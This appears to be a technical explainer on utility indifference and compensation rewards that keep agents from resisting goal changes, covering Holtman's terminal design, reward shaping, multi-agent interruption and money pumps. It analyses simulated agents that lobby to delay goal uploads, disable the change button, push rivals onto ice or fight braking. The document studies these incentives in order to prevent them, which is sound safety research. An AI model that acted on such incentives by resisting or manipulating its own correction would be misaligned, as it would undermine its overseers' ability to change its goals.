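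c_t = V_{t−1}(h_t) − V_t(h_t),

the value of the previous goal minus the value of the new one. The term arrives together with the reward for the step before, r_{t−1}. Armstrong and Åslund multiply it by γ, because the goal values start counting one step later than that reward.

They prove by working backwards that the agent always pursues its current goal as if it were permanent. Suppose the run has a fixed length and there is no discounting. The last action earns only a reward on the goal in force at the time, since no later reward remains to compensate for. The agent therefore takes the best action for that goal. Now take any earlier step t, and assume that from t + 1 onwards the agent expects V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}), the value of whatever goal it has by then. Its action at step t then brings

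r_t + [V_t(h_{t+1}) − V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})] + V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) = r_t + V_t(h_{t+1}).

The new goal cancels out, whatever it is. An agent that kept u_t forever would maximise the same right-hand side, so the agent takes the best action for u_t and expects a value of V_t(h_t). The argument for step t − 1 assumes this result, so it can be repeated back to the first step.

When the agent can't see the switches, Armstrong and Åslund have it pursue an average of the possible goals, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent can make 5 paperclips or 4 staples per step, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the switches are set to paperclips and a 30% chance that they are set to staples. A step spent on paperclips is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and a step spent on staples is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2. If new evidence lowers the probability of paperclips to 40%, the values become 2.0 and 2.4, and the agent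 makes staples instead.

The averaged goal shifts a little with every piece of evidence, so it can change at every step. The drawback of compensating the agent for these shifts is that it would treat its present average as permanent, so it would not give up even one paperclip to find out how the switches are set.

### A terminal for uploading goals

Holtman's agent has an input terminal instead of a fixed table, and authorised people can use the terminal to upload any reward function, including one that makes the agent switch itself off. Holtman suggests that a friendlier version could take spoken instructions, such as a request for coffee or an order not to drive over the cat.

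Compensation removes what the agent would otherwise gain by manipulating people into uploading a function that gives enormous rewards. Designers could penalize manipulation instead, but Holtman expects that an agent with so much to gain would look hard for loopholes in the penalties.

Holtman models the agent's world as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The state has three parts:

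- i, a signal from the terminal that carries the current goal
- p, a signal that carries the goal from one step earlier
- x, everything else, including the people's minds and the hardware of the terminal

The agent needs p because its reward can depend only on the present state and the next one, so it could not otherwise detect that i had changed. Armstrong and Åslund's agent doesn't need such a signal, because it acts on its whole history. Holtman's constraint C1 makes p reliable:

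P(i′p′x′ | ipx, a) > 0 ⇒ p′ = i.

That is, whatever the agent does, the next value of p is the present value of i.

The outer objective, which Holtman calls the container reward function, pays the following for a step from state ipx to state i′p′x′:

i(x, x′) + V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx).

The first part is the reward the current goal gives for the step, and the rest is the compensation term, which is zero whenever i = p. In the notation above, i is u_t and p is u_{t−1}, so the container reward is r_t + c_t. Holtman's earlier design, in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, added the same kind of difference once, when somebody pressed a button. The terminal version extends it to any number of uploads.

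The earlier example of the three-step paperclip agent shows how the compensation works. The agent's goal changes from u (5 paperclips per step) to v (4 staples) to w (3 thumbtacks), and there is no discounting.

| Step | Current goal i | Previous goal p | Reward on i | Compensation V_p − V_i | Container reward | Total from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | u | 5 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
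| 2 | v | u | 4 | 10 − 8 = +2 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | w | v | 3 | 4 − 3 = +1 | 4 | 4 |

The agent collects 15 points, the same total it would have collected if its goal had been paperclips throughout. The compensation terms are smaller than the +7 and +5 it received when its goals scored complete histories, because it now keeps the points it earned under earlier goals.

### Why the agent treats its current goal as permanent

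The last column of the table equals V_p at every step. In step 2, for example, the agent is making staples but still has 10 points to come, as many as two steps of making paperclips would bring. Holtman proves that W = V_p in general, where W(ipx) is the highest expected container reward from state ipx on.

The proof starts with an agent that has no steps left, for which W and V_p are both zero. Suppose that the claim holds with n steps left, and consider an agent with n + 1. The best it can expect is

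W(ipx) = max over a of E[ i(x, x′) + V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx) + γW(i′p′x′) ].

By assumption, W(i′p′x′) equals V_{p′}(i′p′x′), and by C1, p′ is i. So the last term is γV_i(i′p′x′). The agent's action doesn't affect V_p(ipx) or V_i(ipx), which depend only on the state it is already in, so they can move outside the maximum:

W(ipx) = V_p(ipx) − V_i(ipx) + max over a of E[ i(x, x′) + γV_i(i′p′x′) ].

The maximum on the right is V_i(ipx) by definition, so it cancels, leaving W = V_p. The agent chooses its action as an agent with i as its permanent goal would, because both maximise the same expression.

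If C1 holds, the compensated agent has Holtman's safety property S1, meaning that in every state it takes the same action as an agent that maximises the current goal i and never changes it. Both agents must break ties between equally good actions in the same way. The result extends to endless runs if γ is below 1 and the rewards share a common bound. The last step of Holtman's printed proof mistakenly has V_i instead of V_p, which the induction before it establishes.

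S1 places no conditions on the process that produces the updates. Suppose a coin toss before every step sets the agent's goal to either paperclips or staples, and the agent has 100 steps, starting with paperclips. If the goal changes to staples with 60 steps left, the compensation is 300 − 240 = +60. If it changes back one step later, the compensation is 236 − 295 = −59. The two compensations add up to one point, which replaces the point the agent lost by making 4 staples instead of 5 paperclips in that step. The agent finishes with 500 points however the coin lands.

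At time t, Armstrong and Åslund's agent expects V_t(h_t), while Holtman's expects V_{t−1}(h_t). These values differ only because of when the agent receives the compensation. Armstrong and Åslund's agent receives it as the new goal arrives, so it is no longer part of the expected future reward, whereas Holtman's receives it during the following step, so it still is.

### Where the score comes from

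Regrouping the agent's rewards gives a shorter proof that also works for agents that act badly. Over a whole run, the agent collects the sum of γ^t (r_t + c_t), with c_0 = 0. The compensation term at step t + 1 contains V_t(h_{t+1}), which is the value of the goal in force at step t, measured after that step. Moving it into the entry for step t gives

Total = V_0(h_0) + Σ γ^t [ r_t + γV_t(h_{t+1}) − V_t(h_t) ].

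Each bracket now contains only one goal, u_t. It compares the agent's prospects under u_t before the step with what the agent earned in the step plus its prospects under u_t afterwards.

Write Q_t(h_t, a_t) for the score on u_t that an agent would expect if it took action a_t and then pursued u_t well. V_t(h_t) is the highest value that Q_t can take, so the difference

g_t = V_t(h_t) − Q_t(h_t, a_t)

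is the action's shortfall, which is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. The rest of the bracket is the difference between how the step turned out and how the agent expected it to turn out after choosing a_t. Call it e_t. It averages zero if the agent's estimates are right. So

Total = V_0(h_0) − Σ γ^t g_t + Σ γ^t e_t.

The agent starts with the value of its first goal, loses points whenever its action is not the best one for its current goal, and gains or loses points by chance. No policy can average more than V_0(h_0), and a policy reaches that average only if it takes the best action for the current goal at every step. The agent can always do this, so S1 follows without backward induction.

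The formula also gives the points an agent loses by preventing a goal change or by not pursuing its current goal. In the three-step example, the agent that gave up 2 paperclips to prevent a change finished with 13 points instead of 15 because its shortfall was 2. If it instead allows the changes but makes thumbtacks in step 2, when its goal is staples, its shortfall is 4 and it finishes with 11.

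The shortfall includes lasting effects. If the agent breaks its paperclip machine while its goal is paperclips, it loses all the paperclips it could have made until the end of the run, even if its goal is about to change. It loses nothing by breaking the staple machine, provided that this doesn't reduce its output of paperclips. For the same reason, it may invest in equipment it will never use.

### The resemblance to reward shaping

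Each bracket in the regrouped sum has the form of a well-known device in reinforcement learning. Designers often use reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to help an agent learn, but the extra rewards can change what the agent does. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give an example in which an agent loses 1 point for each step and gains a bonus of 3 for each step towards a goal. A step forwards and a step back then gain it 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the agent does better by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem with an agent learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards its goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

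The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In Klassen's example, a step back now costs the 3 points that the step forwards earned, so the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before anyone added a bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that with extra rewards of this form, the best policies are exactly the ones that were best without them.

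The bracket r_t + γV_t(h_{t+1}) − V_t(h_t) is the reward on u_t plus such a term, with the goal value of u_t as the potential. Klassen notes that this potential makes the value of every state zero. The bracket then averages zero for the best action and less for every other action, so the agent can recognise the best action by looking one step ahead. This suits an agent whose goal may last only one step, because it can choose each action under the current goal alone.

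However, the theorem of Ng and colleagues doesn't cover compensation, because it concerns a fixed reward. Its extra terms cancel because each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. When the goal changes, these two potentials differ, so the terms no longer cancel.

Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change with time. Their version gives the arrival state its new potential, so the terms cancel again. If a designer applied it here, with the value of each current goal as the potential, the agent would receive

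r_t + γV_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) − V_t(h_t)

at each step, and would behave just as it did without any extra reward. If it resisted changes before, it would still resist them. Compensation instead values the arrival state by the old goal. The difference between the two schemes at step t is γ[V_t(h_{t+1}) − V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})], which is the next compensation term, discounted by one step. Shaping is useful because it leaves the agent's best policy alone, whereas the purpose of compensation is to change it.

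### Who controls the terminal

S1 describes how the agent acts at each moment. Under Holtman's other property, S2, the agent doesn't care which people or processes will set the terminal's two signals from now on.

To make this precise, Holtman splits the probabilities of the next state into a part that determines the next signals and a part that determines x′, the rest of the world. Take two worlds that differ only in the first part. In one, a careful committee might decide on the uploads, and in the other, a vandal. S2 requires the agent to take the same action in both worlds whenever it is in the same state. This holds if C1 holds together with a further constraint, C2:

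P(x′ | i₁p₁x, a) = P(x′ | i₂p₂x, a) for all values of the signals.

C2 means that changing the signals alone would affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions.

The proof uses S1. The compensated agent acts as a permanent i-maximiser, so the proof must check whether a permanent i-maximiser would act differently in the two worlds. Its reward depends only on x and x′. By C2, the signals don't influence x′, so neither the content of the later signals nor who sends them matters to this agent.

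S1 alone is not enough, as a variation on the wire supplier shows. Suppose the supplier can read the signal i inside the agent's computer and gives a discount that raises output from 5 paperclips to 6 in every step where i is the paperclip goal, which violates C2. Over three steps, a permanent paperclip-maximiser would make 18 paperclips if i never changed, and 6 + 5 + 5 = 16 if it changed after the first step. S1 still holds, so the compensated agent copies this maximiser and would give up up to 2 paperclips in step 1 to stop the upload.

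Holtman says that C2 is surprisingly hard to put into plain words. The i and p in the formulas are the digital copies that the agent's computer processes, while the physical terminal is part of x. So S2 doesn't make the agent indifferent to the physical terminal, whose parts it may still want. C2 also rules out a sensor in the outside world that reads the digital copies directly, but allows a sensor in the terminal that measures signals matching them perfectly.

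A learning agent can satisfy S2 even in a world that breaks C2. Holtman describes an agent that learns to predict x′ from x and its own action, ignoring i and p. C1 and C2 hold in its model by construction, however inaccurate the model is otherwise, so the agent has property S2 from the moment it is switched on. Holtman also states without proof that the agent would behave the same if it always predicted that the next upload would repeat the current goal. The supplier's discount would no longer tempt such an agent, because its model couldn't represent the connection between the signal and the discount.

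### Lobbying in the car factory

Holtman tested the design in the simulated car factory from the earlier example of a delayed round trip. As before, a petrol car is worth 2 points before the upload and −2 after it, and an electric car is always worth 1. The discount factor is now 0.9. In each of the 25 steps, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and use the spare resources to lobby, which delays the upload by L steps. Without lobbying, the upload comes after the sixth step. Holtman varied L, the agent's lobbying power, from 0 to 5.

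The simulated agent has a perfect model of its world and finds the best plan. The simulation therefore checks the mathematics and demonstrates what the formula does, but it is not evidence of how a trained system would behave.

An uncompensated agent that doesn't lobby earns a discounted total of about 140 points, against 186 if it could build petrol cars under the old goal for all 25 steps. It loses 46 points because of the upload, so it has a motive to lobby. For each step it lobbies, it gives up one petrol car, worth 2 points, but each step of delay lets it earn 20 points instead of 10.

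| Lobbying power L | Agent without compensation | Agent with compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doesn't lobby, upload after step 6 | Doesn't lobby, upload after step 6 |
| 0.2 | Lobbies once, upload one step later | The same |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | Lobbies in most steps before a much later upload | The same |
| 0.8 and 1 | Lobbies until the upload comes too late to matter | The same |
| 2 | Lobbies in every second step from step 6 on, no upload | The same |
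| 5 | Lobbies in every fifth step from step 6 on, no upload | The same |

Most of the middle column follows from how long lobbying can delay the upload. An agent that lobbies in every step can delay it until about step 6 / (1 − L), which is step 10 for L = 0.4 and step 15 for L = 0.6. For L = 0.8 it is step 30, after the factory has closed. When L is 1 or more, each lobbying step delays the upload by at least one step, so the agent can put it off for as long as it likes.

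The compensated agent never lobbied at any level. With 19 steps remaining at the upload, the petrol goal is worth about 173 points and the electric goal about 86.5. The agent receives the difference, 86.5, which is worth 46 at the start of the run and exactly makes up for the loss from the upload. It expects 186 points whatever the people do, and each lobbying step would reduce this by 2 points, discounted to the start.

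Without compensation, designers would have to balance the rewards by hand to remove the agent's incentive to lobby. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman gave an uncompensated agent a lobbying power of 0.6, let it lobby for an earlier or a later change, and varied the reward for an electric car after the change. The agent lobbied for a later change at rewards of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and for an earlier one at 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The only reward at which it did not lobby was 2, the same as the reward for a petrol car before the change. The designers would have to set this balance before starting the agent, because if people chose the reward at the time of the change, the agent could lobby over that choice too. The compensated agent calculates the balance itself when the change comes.

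The compensated agent refrains from lobbying only because lobbying uses resources. In another experiment, Holtman let the agent press or disable the button that changes its goal, and varied how many cars the agent produced while doing so. When either action reduced output by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When output stayed the same, all three options were equally good plans in the simulation. When output rose by 1%, the agent would either press or disable the button, with no preference between the two. Holtman therefore recommends designing the button so that tampering with it takes a lot of physical resources.

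The compensated agent doesn't protect people from their own mistakes either. If they restore the petrol goal, as in the earlier round trip, the agent lets them, even though this raises the risk of runaway global warming in their world. Holtman says the design mainly makes the agent safer, not the whole toy world.

In a second version of the factory, the compensated agent did lobby. If the factory keeps building petrol cars after people upload the electric goal, they conclude that something is broken, and after three steps they attack the factory and permanently disable the equipment for petrol cars. The real agent never provokes this attack, because it obeys the upload at once. But V_p is the score of an imaginary agent that ignores the upload, and people would attack that agent's factory. Delaying the upload delays the imaginary attack, which raises V_p and so raises the real agent's expected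 score.

The agent lobbied at powers from 0.4 to 0.8, but not at 0.3 or below, or at 1 or above. A weak agent gains too little from lobbying, and a strong one doesn't need to lobby before the upload because the imaginary agent can easily put off the attack afterwards. Holtman finds it encouraging that the incentive disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. But that result seems to depend on the rules of this world, where the imaginary agent gets three steps' warning and can use the same lobbying power to delay the attack.

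S2 holds throughout this experiment because the agent cares about the attack, which is part of x, and not the signals themselves. Holtman doubts that any design can fully remove such incentives in real life, but accepts this limitation mainly because nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects manipulation, whereas the terminal's signals are easy to supply.

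## Several agents whose goals change

A compensation term covers a change to the agent's own goal. When several agents share a world, each is also affected by the others' goals, because those goals determine how the others behave. An agent that is indifferent to every change to its own goal may still gain a lot from a change to another agent's goal.

### A race on ice

Armstrong and Åslund show this with two self-driving cars that train against each other on a cold track. The race that matters will take place later on a tropical track, so the controllers don't want the cars to learn to avoid ice. Whenever a car skids, its controllers brake it remotely. While the brake is on, the car's goal changes from winning to one that has a value of zero whatever happens, so the car has no reason to resist the brake. A compensation term makes up for the victory the car may have lost.

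Winning is worth 1 and losing 0. Car 1 has a 60% chance of winning and Car 2 a 40% chance. If Car 2 forces Car 1 onto a patch of ice, the controllers brake Car 1 and Car 2 is certain to win. Car 1 receives a compensation term of 0.6 − 0 = +0.6, so it is indifferent to this. Car 2 receives no compensation term because its goal hasn't changed, and its expected reward rises from 0.4 to 1. It would give up almost 0.6 in reward to force Car 1 onto the ice. In time, Car 1 learns the same tactic against Car 2.

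Compensation makes the tactic easier, because the victim no longer tries to stay off the ice. A race has one winner, so the two expected rewards should add up to 1, but with the brake on they add up to 1.6. The cars together gain from every braking, and Car 1 would voluntarily drive onto the ice in return for a small favour from Car 2.

Armstrong and Åslund fix this by giving Car 2 a compensation term too, equal to its expected value before the braking minus its expected value afterwards, which is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.

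| | Car 1 | Car 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward without the brake | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Expected reward with the brake on Car 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, plus compensation for changes to the car's own goal | 0.6 | 1 |
| The same, plus compensation for changes to either goal | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With both terms in place, neither car gains or loses anything when the controllers use the brake. Armstrong and Åslund conclude that neither car will try to force itself or its rival onto or off the ice. This is slightly too strong, because their figures assume that a skid by itself doesn't reduce Car 1's chance. Both halves of a compensation term refer to the moment of braking, when Car 1 is already on the ice. Suppose that skidding without any braking would raise Car 2's chance to 0.7. The terms are then +0.3 and −0.3, and Car 2 expects 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 after forcing its rival onto the ice, against 0.4 if it races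 normally. The compensation cancels only the gain from braking, so Car 2 still gains by forcing Car 1 onto the ice, and Car 1 will learn to avoid it.

### Compensating every agent for every change

The general formula extends the single-agent design, in which switches in the world select the current goal. Now each combination of settings selects a goal for every agent. Write V_t^i(h) for the reward that agent i expects, from history h on, if all the agents pursue the goals they hold at time t and no goal ever changes again. The compensation term for agent i at time t is

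c_t^i = V_{t−1}^i(h_t) − V_t^i(h_t).

The other agents' goals affect both halves through those agents' behaviour. When only Car 1's goal changes, Car 2 has the same goal in both halves, but it races a moving rival in one and a stationary rival in the other.

The terms also work for repeated changes. Suppose the controllers release the brake once Car 1 has fallen behind and its chance of winning is down to 0.2. At the release, Car 1 receives 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 and Car 2 receives 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. Their running totals are then +0.4 and −0.4, so Car 1 again expects 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and Car 2 expects 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Each running total offsets the change in that car's chance of winning while the brake was on.

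Mutual indifference has a drawback that the single-agent version doesn't have. Each agent now acts as though every agent's goal were permanent, not just its own. While Car 1's brake is on, Car 2 behaves as if Car 1 will never move again, so it has no reason to hurry. If Car 2 dawdles and its chance of winning is only 0.5 when the brake is released, its term is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, which brings its running total to −0.1, and it still expects 0.4. Without compensation for changes to Car 1's goal, Car 2 would have used the time to build up a lead. Controllers who use the brake often would therefore train Car 2 to slow down whenever Car 1 stops.

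### What the agents must know and agree on

The formula needs a rule that takes all the agents' goals and returns a policy for each agent. Armstrong and Åslund leave the choice of rule open. It could be Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy, or a rule for agents of limited rationality. Armstrong and Åslund do require that each agent can compute its own policy and cannot improve its expected reward by departing from it, where the rule defines what counts as improving.

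Their proof uses backward induction, like the one for a single agent, but needs one more property. Suppose that, under two lists of reward functions, every agent has the same expected total after any possible next step, provided that everyone behaves optimally from then on. The rule must then recommend the same actions now under both lists. Armstrong and Åslund call this a lemma, but it works as a condition on the rule. A rule that chose between equilibria based only on the next step's reward would violate it, because compensation can move reward from one step to another without changing the total.

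In the basic version, every agent sees all the switch settings and everyone's actions, and all of them use the same probabilities. Armstrong and Åslund relax each of these assumptions. When agents have separate observations, each has to consider what the others may have seen to estimate how they will act. An agent that cannot see the switches pursues an average of its possible goals, as in the single-agent case, and has to estimate the averages the others are pursuing.

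If the agents' probabilities differ, each compensation term must use the estimates of the agent that receives it. Suppose Car 1 rates its own chance at 0.7, while Car 2 rates its own at 0.4. The terms are then +0.7 and −0.6, which no longer cancel, but each car is indifferent by its own estimates. If the controllers gave Car 1 only +0.6, it would expect to lose 0.1 from a braking event and would try to avoid one.

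### Manheim's objections

David Manheim, who had classified the ways several AI systems can fail together in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), discussed the design with Armstrong in the comments. Manheim saw the race as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. Manheim said the fault in the race is obvious, but that in general a designer would have to understand the agents' strategic motives to notice that anything needed fixing.

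Armstrong replied that this was not a Goodhart effect, because ordinary indifference is designed to make each agent indifferent to its own interruptions, and indifference to other agents' interruptions needs a separate design. Manheim answered that solving this problem should also do much to stop agents from exploiting each other in general. Armstrong asked whether the design in the post didn't already stop agents from exploiting interruptions.

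Armstrong seems right about the diagnosis, since no measure in the race is a proxy for something else. But the reply doesn't help a designer notice such a fault in a system less transparent than two cars and a patch of ice. In his last comment, Manheim granted that the design was a step in the right direction and listed problems that it assumes away. Armstrong didn't respond to that list, so readers have to weigh the objections against the design itself.

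Manheim's first objection is that the design seems to assume a unique optimum. Strictly, it needs only a rule that picks one, but the agents must then behave as that rule predicts. For example, two warehouse robots might have to use the same aisle to get anything done. They earn 3 each if both take the wide aisle and 1 each if both take the narrow one. Both arrangements are equilibria, because a robot that switches aisles alone earns nothing. If the designers retire robot A, robot B earns 2 working alone. B's term is 3 − 2 = +1 if the rule picks the wide aisle, and 1 − 2 = −1 if it picks the narrow one. If the rule picks the wide aisle but the robots have settled into the narrow one, B expects 1 if A stays and 2 + 1 = 3 if A is retired. B would therefore give up almost 2 to have A retired.

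The race doesn't show this difficulty because it is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each player's expected reward is the same in every equilibrium, so it doesn't matter which one the rule picks. The difficulty remains for most groups of agents, because they have partly common interests.

Manheim also pointed out that the designers must know a lot about all the agents, and that agents joining later could upset the indifference of existing agents. Suppose a third car enters, and the chances of winning become 0.5 for Car 1, 0.3 for Car 2 and 0.2 for Car 3. If the controllers brake Car 1, Car 2's chance rises to 0.6 and Car 3's to 0.4. The table shows what happens if Cars 1 and 2 still use the terms from the two-car race and Car 3 is compensated only for changes to its own goal.

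| | Expects without the brake | Expects with the brake on Car 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | +0.1 |
| Car 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 | −0.3 |
| Car 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

Car 1 now wants the brake, Car 2 wants to prevent it, and Car 3 will push Car 1 onto the ice. The errors for Cars 1 and 2 disappear if they notice Car 3's arrival, because each agent recalculates its terms from its current estimates, which give +0.5 and −0.3. But Cars 1 and 2 cannot make Car 3 indifferent. Only Car 3's designers can, so the objection stands wherever agents come from designers who don't cooperate.

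The compensation terms have definite values before anyone adds them, because the formula uses the policies that would be optimal for the plain goals, without any compensation. The proof then shows that agents with compensation choose the same policies. This answers Manheim's doubt about whether the calculation is stable, which arose because the compensation depends on the agents' optimal policies and those policies might depend on the compensation. Manheim was also concerned that anyone who can compute another agent's reward function could probably hijack that agent. The design makes hijacking through the switches unprofitable, but it doesn't address any other route.

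The last objection, which stands in full, concerns counterfactuals, meaning claims about what would have happened in circumstances that did not arise. Car 2's term of −0.6 depends on how Car 1 would have reasoned and driven without the brake. Armstrong and Åslund admit that their formula contains "a whole theory of counterfactuals" that they don't supply. This causes a problem when an agent has already done something that the rule wouldn't recommend. Suppose Car 1 blunders onto the ice by itself. The term is calculated as if Car 1 would drive perfectly from then on, which gives Car 2 a chance of 0.4. Car 2 has just watched the blunder and puts its own chance at 0.7. If the term stays at 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, Car 2 expects 0.7 without the brake and 0.4 with it, so it will try to stop the controllers from braking its rival. Designers could base the term on Car 2's own forecast instead, but they would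 then need a theory of how imperfect agents behave.

### Learning from other agents' interruptions

Armstrong and Åslund adapted their race from *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that learn by trial and error while people occasionally take over their controls. In the paper's example, Adam and Bob ride in two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. The cars earn reward for speed and lose some for driving too close together. Adam sometimes takes the controls and brakes, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car learns to tailgate, because the penalty for driving too close is smaller than the reward it loses when Adam brakes. When it snows and Adam needs to brake, Bob's car is too close for him to do it safely.

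These interruptions temporarily change what an agent does but not its goal. Armstrong's 2017 post on compensatory rewards explains why agents that use off-policy learning methods need no compensation when they are interrupted. These methods estimate how good an action would be if the agent acted well afterwards, whatever it actually does next. Interruptions don't change this estimate, so the two halves of the compensation term are equal and the term is zero.

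For a single learner, Orseau and Armstrong had defined safe interruptibility in 2016 as the ability to learn, despite interruptions, a policy that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on the policies of the rest, and learning may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore put conditions on the learning process instead of its end point:

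- The agents go on trying every action in every state without end, even as the probability that they obey an interruption approaches 1.
- Given the agents' present estimates, the current state and the action taken, the probability of each possible new estimate doesn't depend on how often people interrupt.

Whether learners meet the second condition depends on what they can observe. Joint action learners see what every agent did and keep a separate estimate for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that these learners meet both conditions if they explore enough and use a neutral learning rule, in which interruptions affect the update and the data only through the actions taken. Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, is neutral, but the related method SARSA is not, because it learns from the agent's next action, which may be an interruption.

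Independent learners see only their own actions, and for them the result fails even with Q-learning. The proof uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if their choices match. Interruptions occur with probability θ and force agent A to choose 0 and agent B to choose 1. Suppose B currently prefers 1 and acts randomly with probability ε. When A chooses 0, it earns the point only if B is not interrupted, acts randomly and picks 0, which has probability (ε/2)(1 − θ). With ε = 0.1, that is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when θ is 0.9. A learns to rate 0 lower because people interrupt B, although A cannot detect those interruptions.

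The remedy is to tell all the agents after every step whether any of them was interrupted, and to have them discard the interrupted steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that independent learners then meet the definition too. Discarding these steps is harmless here because an interruption depends on the state, not on the outcome of the step. If people could label a step as interrupted after seeing its outcome, they could remove every visit to some state from the data, and the agents would conclude that they could never reach that state.

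The exploration condition becomes harder to meet as the number of agents grows. In one of the schedules that El Mhamdi and colleagues prove sufficient, the probability of ignoring an interruption falls as 1 divided by the m-th root of the number of visits to the state, where m is the number of agents. After 10,000 visits, a lone agent would ignore one interruption in 10,000. With two agents, each would ignore one in 100, and with four agents, each would ignore one in 10. The schedule allows for the worst case, in which people try to interrupt every agent at every step, so a schedule that falls faster may be enough in practice.

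These guarantees cover how the agents' estimates change from one step to the next, but some of Manheim's difficulties return when the agents act on those estimates. In competitive games, neutral rules such as minimax Q-learning require each agent to know the others' estimates. In games with several equilibria, interruptions can still steer the group towards one of them, because the agents learn more about the situations that interruptions make more common. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and a table with a separate entry for each estimate. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network could overfit to the states into which interruptions push the agents, and they suggest training it more often on steps taken long after the last interruption.

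## Losses and errors that grow with the number of changes

Exact compensation keeps an agent's expected score the same through every goal change, but it doesn't preserve the agent's money, stock or equipment. A designer can ignore most of these losses if the goal changes once, but not when they recur over hundreds of changes, and the agent's score gives it no reason to avoid them.

### Trading before a predictable change

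Armstrong's 2015 post *Less exploitable value-updating agent* describes a trader who profits whenever everyone knows that an agent's goal is about to change. Suppose the goal changes from u, which values paperclips, to v, which values staples. Before the change, the trader sells the agent paperclips for staples. Afterwards, the trader sells the staples back for paperclips, keeping a margin on both trades.

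Philosophers call a victim of such trades a money pump. In the standard case, a person pays a small sum for each trade and ends up where they started, but with less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses this case to defend the axioms of expected utility theory. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, Bales calls an agent exploitable if somebody can offer it a series of trades that leads to a guaranteed loss of something valued.

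Suppose that in Armstrong's case the trader can swap paperclips and staples one for one elsewhere, but charges the agent 10%. The agent starts with 100 staples, and each goal depends on what the agent owns at the end. Under u, staples are useful only for exchange, and the agent acts as though u were permanent, so it accepts 90 paperclips for its staples. When its goal changes to v, it swaps those for 81 staples, and it loses another 10% each time its goal switches again.

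| Changes so far | Agent's stock after trading | Running total | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 paperclips | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 81 staples | 9 | 90 |
| 2 | 72.9 paperclips | 17.1 | 90 |
| 10 | 31.4 paperclips | 58.6 | 90 |
| 20 | 10.9 paperclips | 79.1 | 90 |

After 20 changes the trader has taken 89 of the 100 items, but the agent still expects 90 points. At each change, the compensation term equals the margin the agent is about to lose. The agent is therefore not exploited according to the measure it maximises, but whoever wanted the paperclips or staples bears the loss.

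Competition between traders would reduce the margin, and the agent would lose nothing if they exchanged one for one. A trader without competitors could take almost everything in one exchange, because the agent gains from accepting even one paperclip for all its staples. The post also describes a version with a loan, in which the trader borrows £1 million from the agent and promises to repay £2 million tomorrow if the agent still has its present goal. The agent agrees, although everyone knows that its goal will have changed by then.

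Armstrong argued as early as 2010, in the comments on the original off-switch proposal, that an AI whose utility changed with every new piece of information would be open to money pumps and would remove this weakness when it improved itself. A commenter replied that a pump needs repeated cycles and that nobody can trade with an agent that is switched off. The commenter compared the agent to a woman whose wants change when she becomes pregnant, although her utility function stays the same. Somebody might buy children's toys from her before the pregnancy and sell them back later, which would be fine if she hadn't known she would become pregnant. Armstrong answered that the right comparison was with somebody who could switch her pregnancy on and off and trade the toys each time.

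Armstrong and the commenter turned out to be using the word "utility" differently. The commenter pointed out that indifference doesn't require a changing utility function, because only the value of being switched off has to change.

Both were partly right. The outer objective is fixed, as the commenter said, so the agent has no reason to remove compensation to stop the losses. But Armstrong's repeated toy sales are the same trade as the repeated exchanges of paperclips and staples. A trader who profits from these exchanges also gains from extra goal changes and might lobby the designers for them, and an indifferent agent wouldn't object.

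### The repair and its price

Armstrong's repair is so far an example, not a general method. An agent has £10, two days, and a machine that can create or destroy a paperclip or a staple for £1. Its objective is u + Xv, where u scores paperclips, v scores staples, and X is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The agent learns X at the end of the first day. The first five paperclips count one point each, and any more count half a point each. Staples are scored the same way, except that X determines whether the agent scores by creating or destroying them.

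The best plan scores 10 points: make five paperclips on the first day, keep £5, and spend it on staples once X is known. A compensated agent that held u on the first day and v on the second would spend all £10 on paperclips immediately, in case the machine broke down. It would score 7.5 points of u and have no money left for v. The agent with the objective u + Xv saves money because its single objective covers both days.

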